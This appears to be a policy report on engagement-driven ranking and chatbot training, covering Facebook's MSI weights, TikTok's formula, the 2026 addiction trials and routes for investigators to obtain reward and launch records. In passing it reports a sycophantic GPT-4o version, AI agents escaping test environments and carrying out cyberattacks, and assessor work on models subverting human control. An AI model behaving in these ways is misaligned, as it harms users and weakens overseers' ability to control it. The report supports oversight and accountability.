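The internal Facebook papers that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 included the weights that Google's leak lacked. In late 2017, users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. According to Rachel Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company responded that December with a plan to rank the News Feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave each kind of interaction a number of points. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) published some of the values in The Wall Street Journal.

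| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. Before that adjustment, a post with 100 likes scored 100 and a post with ten significant comments scored 300, whether the commenters were congratulating the writer or insulting each other.

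Publishers noticed the effect of the point values before they could see the values themselves. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral. His example, a list mocking white people's habits, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti blamed the new ranking system. The point values make his explanation much more plausible than the post's popularity alone could, because under them an angry argument would rank above a pleasant article that people merely liked.

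The five points for emoji reactions became the best-known detail, since "angry" counted as much as "love". According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave reactions more weight than likes because it reasoned that they showed a post had made a greater emotional impression. Before the change, an employee asked on an internal message board whether it would fill the feed with controversial posts. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that staff dropped a plan to reduce the weight in 2019, and that the company cut it to 1.5 points in 2020. Anyone who uses these papers to explain what a person saw in Facebook's feed therefore has to know the date as well as the formula. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* warns that the published details come from past documents and may not match the current version.

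The point values alone don't show what Facebook was trying to achieve. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented MSI as a way to prioritise personal connections, according to Gizmodo, which published many of the papers. Giving 30 points to a comment fits that aim, since friends comment on each other's posts, but it fits an effort to reverse a decline in usage equally well. The evidence for the second aim comes from the charts and plans that Metz describes. Facebook may have sincerely held both aims.

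Facebook used MSI to evaluate changes to its product as well as to rank posts. In an undated internal post, an employee proposed taking a change that had reduced misinformation and extending it to more kinds of content. Staff would judge the experiment partly by its effect on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". The two uses correspond roughly to a chatbot developer's selection criterion and training reward, respectively. A document that mentioned MSI without context could have been about either use.

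### TikTok's scoring formula

In December 2021 Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, a column for The New York Times, described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". It explains how TikTok's recommender gives each video a score and shows users the videos with the highest scores. The formula is:

score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

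Smith's column didn't define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* offers a sensible reading, in which each P is the predicted chance that the user will take a particular action, E is the estimated time they will spend watching, and each V is the value TikTok places on that behaviour. The formula has the same structure as the weighted sum of rewards that developers use to train chatbots.

The document doesn't give the values of V, and the ranking depends on them. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a like and an expected playtime of 20 seconds, and another has a 30% chance and 8 seconds. If we ignore the other two terms and count each second as 1, the first video ranks higher when a like is worth 10, with a score of 21 against 11. The second ranks higher when a like is worth 100, with 38 against 30. So readers of the document can tell that TikTok counts both likes and watching time, but not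 which of these two videos it would rank higher.

*The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021) quotes a report on the document in which the company's "ultimate goal", stated separately from the formula, is to gain daily active users by increasing retention and the time spent each time someone opens the app. Time spent has a counterpart in the formula, but retention doesn't. This suggests that TikTok scores each video on more immediate behaviour than whether the user will come back tomorrow, presumably in the belief that people who watch and comment will return.

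That inference isn't certain, because the formula is incomplete. In a passage quoted by We Got This Covered, the document calls the formula "highly simplified" and says the real equation is much more complicated. The real equation could include a prediction of return visits. FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) reports that Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, found little detail in it about how TikTok makes its predictions.

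Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* reports that TikTok confirmed the document was authentic and said it had written it for nontechnical employees. That audience explains why the document is so readable and so vague. A similar introduction for new OpenAI employees might reveal that return rate was one of the company's goals, but it would probably leave out the weights used in the reward.

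### The 2026 social media trials

The 2026 trials revealed more about what executives wanted than about how their systems ranked posts. The first, in Los Angeles, concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed jurors internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. According to one document, to win over teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps (Ranked Brief, 2026).

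The evidence about time spent came from Zuckerberg's emails. According to Cursiv News' *Los Angeles Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Landmark Addiction Case*, in 2015 and 2017 he set executives specific goals for increasing the time people spent on Meta's platforms, and wanted them to "reverse the trend" of falling use among teenagers. Cursiv News is a small news site, so the emails themselves would be much better evidence of what he asked for.

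If the report is accurate, the emails prove that Meta's management had time-spent goals at some point. But like Nick Turley's Code Orange memo, they don't show how staff pursued those goals.

On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and liable for failing to warn of their platforms' dangers. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question (Good Morning America, 2026). The $6 million award consisted of $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 in punitive damages against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Jurors could reach this verdict without deciding how either company had used time-spent data to build its product.

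The verdict isn't final. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge let it stand in June, but both companies appealed in July. An appeals court could reverse it on legal grounds, but that wouldn't change what the documents show.

Most of the cases that followed ended before a jury could decide them. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) describes settlements with several teenagers and a school district, and an August agreement under which Meta would pay up to $18 billion in total to nearly every US state and territory. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that this agreement cut short a federal trial in which Zuckerberg was due to testify. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the second trial in Los Angeles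 ended on 2 November, when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled. Each settlement removed a chance for witnesses to explain publicly how staff had acted on the goals.

In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay an even larger penalty, $25 billion, but it arose from Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, not from these goals, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

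### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

A ranking system calculates its scores each time someone uses it, so engineers can look up why a result appeared. During his 2025 call, Nayak typed in a query and opened Google's debugging window, which showed each of the ten results with a score for every main signal and a total. OpenAI's engineers can't do the same for a ChatGPT reply, because the reward was used earlier, during training, to change billions of weights, and none of those weights is labelled "thumbs-up" or "predicted return". To find out which signals went into the reward, the engineers would have to check the training records.

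Those records may also cover many stages. For example, usage data influenced the training of Meta's AI characters but was not part of the reward in reinforcement learning. An investigator who obtained only the reward configuration would find no predicted replies in it and could wrongly conclude that usage data had not influenced training.

One document can therefore prove that a company trained on engagement much more easily than it can prove the opposite. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that usage data shaped a model's training, and that if it did, there is a 40% chance that the final reward configuration would show it. If the released model's configuration gives predicted return visits a positive weight, the investigator can be almost certain that usage data shaped the training. Finding no usage data in the configuration would only reduce the probability from 50% to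 about 38%. These numbers are invented, but the same imbalance exists whenever usage data could have entered training in several other ways.

Ranking formulas aren't fully transparent either. TikTok's formula includes the predicted chance of a like, but it doesn't show what data the machine-learning model behind that prediction learned from. Google's newer signals present the same difficulty. Kim explained that engineers design most signals by hand so that they know what to fix when something breaks, and that deep learning makes this harder. Google has tried to break some of its learned signals down into parts that people can understand. As search engines and social media feeds rely more on such models, outsiders will learn less from their formulas, and investigating them will be more like investigating a chatbot.

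The comparison works better for A/B tests and release decisions, where search and chatbot companies keep much the same records. Google's 2017 report on reducing Navboost's data described a proposed change and the experiments behind it. A report on the choice of HH would have the same basic parts, and a reader could tell from it whether HH's return rate counted in its favour without understanding how HH was trained.

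Witnesses may be less useful in a chatbot case than Nayak was in Google's. Navboost had been running for well over a decade, so Nayak, as head of search quality, could confirm from general knowledge that it used clicks. He was less certain about the 2017 change, which he had helped approve but hadn't worked on. When Dintzer asked about the experiments, he could at first say only that he'd be surprised if Google hadn't run several. Most questions about GPT-4o also concern single decisions, such as the weight on a reward in one training run or the reason for preferring one version in April 2025. An executive may have approved the launch without knowing what was in the reward, and the engineer who set the reward may not know why OpenAI preferred HH.

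## Documents that would settle the question, and who can obtain them

Since each witness may know only part of what happened, an investigator also needs records made at the time. For each role, the table lists the documents that would prove a company used an engagement metric and those that would suggest it did not.

| Role | Documents that would prove it | Documents that would count against it |
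|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The released version's reward configuration, with a weight on predicted usage; the definition of the labels behind that prediction; a test with the signal removed | A complete list of the signals and data from every training stage, with nothing derived from usage |
| Selection criterion | The scorecard of all candidates, and a decision memo that gives usage as a reason for the choice | A memo from the time that gives another reason, and a scorecard on which a rejected candidate had better usage figures |
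| Release gate | Written launch criteria with a usage threshold, and a candidate that the threshold blocked | The launch criteria in force at the time, with no usage condition, and the release of a version that staff knew had lowered usage |

A line in a reward configuration such as "user_value: 0.15" shows that a signal counted, but not what it measured. The label definition specifies that. If it reads "1 if the user opened the app the next day", the signal predicts return visits. If it reads "1 if the annotator chose this response", the signal has nothing to do with usage, even if engineers call it an engagement score, as Meta's engineers did with their annotators' rankings.

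Engineers can test whether the signal mattered by training the same model with and without it and comparing the results, which is called an ablation. If the model trained with the signal ends 40% of its answers with a question and the one trained without it only 15%, the signal caused most of the habit. If both do so 40% of the time, the company did train on usage, but something else caused the questions. A court deciding what caused a harm may therefore learn more from the ablation than from the configuration. Developers often run such tests for their own purposes. For example, one version of Meta's assistant gave hearts a weight of zero.

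When the question is how a company chose between candidate models, records of the rejected candidates matter as much as records of the winner. HH reportedly led on both user preference and daily return, so its scorecard might not show which measure decided the choice. The decision memo or related messages could, especially if staff wrote them before the complaints began. When the question is whether a measure served as a gate, written criteria show that the rule existed, and a blocked candidate shows that it had an effect.

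### Weighing three invented documents

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company included return rate in a model's training reward, and then obtains one of three documents. The likelihood ratio, introduced earlier, shows how much each document should change that estimate. All the percentages are invented.

| Document | Chance of finding it if return rate was in the reward | Chance if it wasn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
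|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 5% more daily users | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Scorecard that lists return rate | 95% | 90% | 1.1 | 21% |
| Configuration file with a weight on predicted return | 60% | 1% | 60 | 94% |

The growth target and the scorecard hardly change the estimate because most consumer software companies would have both, regardless of how they train their models. Matching the configuration file would take about 35 independent documents as weak as the growth target.

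A scorecard that names return rate as the metric the decision depends on would be weak evidence that return rate is a training reward, but good evidence that the company selects on it. If 70% of companies that select on return rate would have such a scorecard, and only 10% of other companies would, then the scorecard is seven times as likely to exist at a company that selects on return rate. Finding one would raise a 20% estimate that a company does so to 64%.

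The most doubtful number in the table is the 1% chance of finding the configuration file at a company that didn't train the released model on return rate. A company that runs many experiments will have files for models it never released, so the file's value as evidence depends on how well it can be linked to the model people used. If the chance were 20% instead of 1%, the ratio would fall to 3 and the new probability to 43%.

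### How a genuine document can mislead

The configuration file may describe the wrong version. HH was in use for only a few days, so its configuration can't show what shaped the model that someone talked to in February 2025. Earlier configurations may also matter if the company builds each update on the previous version's weights. A habit the model learned from a reward in January may then persist in May, even though the May configuration leaves that reward out. An investigator therefore needs the configurations of the released version and every version it was built on.

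A training configuration file may belong to an experiment that the company never released. Training systems normally give each run an identifier and save the resulting weights. A separate deployment record lists which saved weights the company offered to users. If the identifiers in the configuration and the deployment record match, the configuration belongs to the released model. Engineers can confirm the match by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents.

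A weight can also be too small to matter, or look large and still not matter. What counts is how much the signal varies between possible responses to the same prompt:

contribution of a signal ≈ its weight × its standard deviation among responses to one prompt

Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Predicted return has a weight of 0.3 but a standard deviation of only 0.002, because a single response barely changes whether someone comes back. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives contributions of 0.07 and 0.0006. Predicted return has 30% of the weight but less than 1% of helpfulness's influence, so a headline about the 30% would be accurate but badly misleading.

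An indirect signal has the opposite effect, because it can make a configuration look free of usage data when it isn't. Suppose the only user signal in the reward is a choice between two answers, which is approval feedback, but the script that prepares the data keeps only choices by people who use the chatbot almost every day. An engagement metric then determines whose approval counts, although it appears nowhere in the reward. Say these heavy users make up 10% of all users and 70% of them prefer the warmer answer, compared with 45% of everyone else. If the script kept one choice from every user, 47.5% would favor the warmer answer and training would slightly discourage warmth. With only heavy users' choices, 70% favor it and training encourages warmth.

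This can happen even without a filter. If heavy users supply 60% of the comparisons because they chat more, 60% of the choices will favour the warmer answer. Nobody at the company has to intend this, so there may be no memo about it. Calling this an engagement reward would be an exaggeration, but it could affect the chatbot in a similar way.

### When a missing document is evidence of absence

Failing to find a document counts against a claim only if the search would probably have found it. If the company did use the metric, the chance of finding nothing is:

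P(nothing found | metric used) = 1 − (chance the document existed × chance the search covered it × chance the company handed it over)

Suppose a court orders a company to produce every reward configuration from every training stage of a model. Reinforcement learning software can't run without settings, so the chance that a configuration existed is perhaps 98%. If the other two chances are 90% and 95%, the chance of finding no usage signal even though the company used one is about 16%. An investigator who initially thought it 50% likely that the company used one should then, if none is found, lower that estimate to about 14%.

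Managers can apply a gate without writing it down, so missing documents are weaker evidence against a gate than against a training reward. If there is only a 60% chance that a usage threshold would appear in the launch criteria, an investigator who runs the same search and finds nothing should still put the probability of a gate at 33%.

How much a missing document proves also depends on who vouches for the search. In California, a company that can't produce a requested document must affirm that it searched diligently and specify whether the document never existed, was destroyed or lost, or is in someone else's hands. A missing document is strong evidence if the company says it never existed, but almost none if the company says it was destroyed. The lack of a leak to the press is much weaker evidence than either, since nobody had a duty to look.

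### Who can obtain the documents

Six routes could lead to these records. Only some cover engagement rewards, and they differ in how much of the material obtained can become public.

| Route | Engagement rewards within its scope? | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Civil discovery | Yes, if plaintiffs request the right records | Whatever reaches open court |
| State attorneys general | Yes | Allegations in a complaint, or the terms of a settlement |
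| US Federal Trade Commission study | Yes, though it has no direct question about rewards | Mostly aggregate or anonymous findings |
| European Commission | Yes, for general-purpose models | Findings without trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers under California's SB 53 | Rarely | Little, unless an authority acts on the report |
| Embedded assessors | Not a stated subject | Reports with redactions |

### Civil discovery and state attorneys general

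The plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases have the most flexible tool, since they can request exactly the documents in the first table. Under California and federal rules, they can also list topics, such as "the reward signals used to train the April 2025 version", and the company must provide someone prepared to testify about them, so the plaintiffs don't have to rely on witnesses who know only part of the story. So far these cases have not made a reward configuration or a candidate scorecard public, and a protective order or a settlement could keep them private permanently.

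State consumer protection laws let attorneys general demand documents and testimony before they sue, although the company can ask a court to narrow the demand. The 42-state subpoena to OpenAI in June 2026 covers both sycophancy and user retention, so engagement rewards are within its scope. What the states receive usually stays confidential during the investigation but can become public if they sue. When 33 states sued Meta in October 2023, much of their complaint was redacted, but a fuller version became public the following month. If the states settle with OpenAI instead, they could negotiate a requirement that it publish the relevant facts.

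### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to answer detailed questions about their chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls these "Section 6(b) orders", which let the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

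The inquiry mainly concerns the effect of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, but the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* also covers ChatGPT's ordinary uses. It defines a companion product to include any program that simulates human communication by offering, for instance, educational or professional advice. Most of its questions go back to January 2022, before any version of GPT-4o existed, and several bear on the three roles.

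| What the order asks for | Role it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How the company trained and fine-tuned each model | Training reward |
| Research, including A/B tests, on what affects the frequency or length of chats or overall engagement | Selection criterion |
| Standards for deployment, including the metrics and thresholds for judging a version, and the job title of whoever approved it | Release gate, and sometimes selection |
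| Plans to increase the number of users or the frequency or length of their chats | None directly; these are targets and motives |
| Any link the company has made between engagement figures and revenue | None directly; this is a motive |

The order also demands all documents about employees' concerns over harmful effects, and it defines documents to include Slack messages. That should cover the Slack channel where OpenAI's Model Behavior team reportedly discussed HH's sycophancy. If anyone there argued for launching HH because people came back to it more, the FTC may already have the message.

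A company official has to swear to the answers and explain any that are incomplete, which makes the answers more reliable than a blog post. But none of the questions is directly about whether engagement data was part of the reward. A company could therefore truthfully describe its training as "reinforcement learning from human feedback" without saying whether it used such data. For most topics, the FTC also requests only documents "sufficient to show" the answer, so a company can choose a few rather than hand over everything it has. If the file contains no reward configuration, that would be weak evidence that none of the company's configurations had a usage signal.

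The public may learn less than the FTC does. In its order, the agency promises to publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It could report that two of the seven companies had trained on predicted return visits without naming them. A reader who knew nothing else would then put the chance that OpenAI was one of the two at 29%. The report would be useful for writing a law but wouldn't settle the question about ChatGPT.

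These studies are also slow. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It does not seem to have published a report on companion chatbots yet.

A second FTC inquiry could lead to more specific findings than the agency's 2025 study because, unlike the study, it can end in a public complaint against a named company. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating the companies since the summer. Washenko (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, covers the subpoenas that followed. The subpoenas may not mention engagement, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported AI agents escaping from test environments and carrying out cyberattacks. But the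 agency describes its subject as possible harm to consumers, which is broad enough to include the reward used to train a chatbot.

### The European Commission

The technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the question directly. Under Annex XI, providers of general-purpose AI models must explain the training process, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". If a model was rewarded for usage, an honest explanation would have to mention it, though a company might write only "helpfulness and safety" unless someone asked for more detail.

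Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. A company that withholds information or gives a false answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose this fine itself, whereas a plaintiff who suspects that a reward configuration is missing has to persuade a judge to act.

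These powers are less useful for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the documentation duties, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT well before then. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, so the duties have applied to it from the start. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI ever put "long-term user satisfaction" into GPT-5's reward, and how it measured that satisfaction.

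It's less certain that the documentation has to cover how a company selects a model and clears it for launch, and nobody has tested the arguments on either side. A company could argue that choosing among finished candidates by how often users return is a business decision and not part of the model's design. The Commission could reply that the Act requires the reasons for key design choices, or that it needs the launch records to assess a risk such as large-scale manipulation.

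The Commission has to protect trade secrets and source code, so a published decision would probably state whether the provider broke the rules but leave out the weights. The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, and on the Commission's template they state whether they trained on data from users' interactions with the model. A "yes" could refer to prompts, thumbs-up ratings or predicted return visits. By early December 2026 the Commission had published no findings about how any company rewarded a chatbot.

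### Whistleblowers

An engineer who worked on a model's reward could settle the question faster than any regulator by disclosing internal documents, as Frances Haugen did for Facebook's point system. She gave her documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as well as to the press. Whether the law protects someone at an AI company who does the same depends on what the document shows and who receives it.

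California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most capable AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act. It covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly protects reports of "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. A training reward that led a chatbot to harm thousands of people in separate incidents wouldn't qualify. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's rules, such as by ignoring the developer's published safety framework, but few frameworks deal with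 engagement.

An older California law is more promising because it protects employees in any industry who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law. If a company had publicly denied training on usage while its configuration showed otherwise, an engineer could report that as deception of consumers. Federal law also gives people immunity from trade secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation. An engineer could therefore give a reward configuration to an attorney general with some protection, but would take a far greater risk by sending it to a newspaper.

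None of these laws leads directly to publication. Under SB 53, the attorney general must publish yearly reports from 2027, but they can contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Most of what the public knows about HH came from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, with little or no such protection. That may be one reason their accounts describe documents but don't include them.

### Embedded assessors

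Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company and use some of its internal systems. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they can watch models develop during training and follow the company's decisions about how to build and deploy them. That would cover all three roles. Anthropic adds that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

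METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the most extensive access so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had received "employee-like access" and would publish its results. The post gives training information as an example of what Anthropic considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

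*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report under this arrangement, examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe which evidence was missing. A similar report on engagement might state that a model had been trained on return visits but withhold the weights, which would give readers an answer but require them to trust the assessor.

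Assessors can also check a company's public wording against its private records. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators compared the company's claims with a private version of the report and other unpublished data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while in the private version the central estimate was only just below two and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. OpenAI's statements about time spent and return visits need the same kind of check, because they are carefully worded and the records behind them are private.

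OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, who will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The announcement doesn't mention engagement, but parts of the work are closely related to it.

| Assessor | Subject | Closest it comes to an engagement reward |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control | A report on what training gave the model incentives to do |
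| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts and saved versions from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Tests for manipulation and deception |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings | Debugging of training runs |

Apollo Research is the most likely to find a reward for engagement. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether training encourages subversion (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They can't answer that without looking at what training rewards. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI will supply relevant training data and records of training interventions. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns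 from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Transluce has a shorter and narrower assignment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, with access that it calls not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more and will report publicly what OpenAI approved and declined, so the public would find out if it asked for a reward configuration and OpenAI refused. The refusal would be weak evidence, because OpenAI would probably want to keep the file secret whatever was in it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full, unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members could ask for the configuration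 themselves.

The programme is least suited to questions about selection and gates. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Without Slack, an assessor who found a scorecard showing that the winning candidate led on return rate might have no way to learn whether anyone considered that when choosing it. All four will study recent models, so none is likely to explain the choice of HH.

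### A disclosure that would answer the question

A company could settle the question for its own models without waiting for these outsiders, but OpenAI's current disclosures don't settle it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an effort to grade AI companies on openness, gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data. The OpenAI passage it quotes lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That wording could cover prompts, thumbs-up ratings and records of which users came back the next day.

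A more useful statement could be very short. For an invented chatbot called Wren, it might read:

> This statement covers Wren 3.2 and every earlier version whose weights we built it on. One training signal predicts whether a user will return the next day. It accounts for between 1% and 5% of the variation in total reward among responses to the same prompt. Thumbs-up ratings were a separate signal. We did not use usage data to choose fine-tuning examples or to decide whose feedback counted. We tested four candidates on users and considered both next-day return and helpfulness in choosing which to release. The one we released ranked second on next-day return and first on helpfulness. We do not launch a candidate that lowers next-day return by more than half a percentage point. Since January, this rule has blocked one candidate and led us to change two others. The heads of training and product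 have checked this statement against the reward configurations, test results and launch records.

A company that made no use of these metrics could replace most of this with one sentence: "No training signal, label, data filter, selection criterion or launch condition came from data on how much people use the product." Omitting any item would leave a loophole. If the sentence covered only training signals, for example, a company could still filter its data to keep only heavy users' choices.

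The Wren statement doesn't reveal the other signals, the exact weights, the design of the reward models or any data, so a competitor couldn't use it to copy the chatbot. Meta has already published far more about its AI characters. If the company still objects that the launch rule is sensitive, it could give the threshold as a range.

One weakness is that a signal with a small share of the reward can still change a model noticeably over many updates. Publishing an ablation result, such as how often the chatbot flatters users with and without the signal, would help, but it requires an extra training run. Another weakness is that the company would be describing itself. An embedded assessor could check the statement against the records without publishing them, and if it turned out to be false, the FTC or a state attorney general could sue for deception. Suing over a phrase like "long-term user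 satisfaction" would be much harder, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what it measures.
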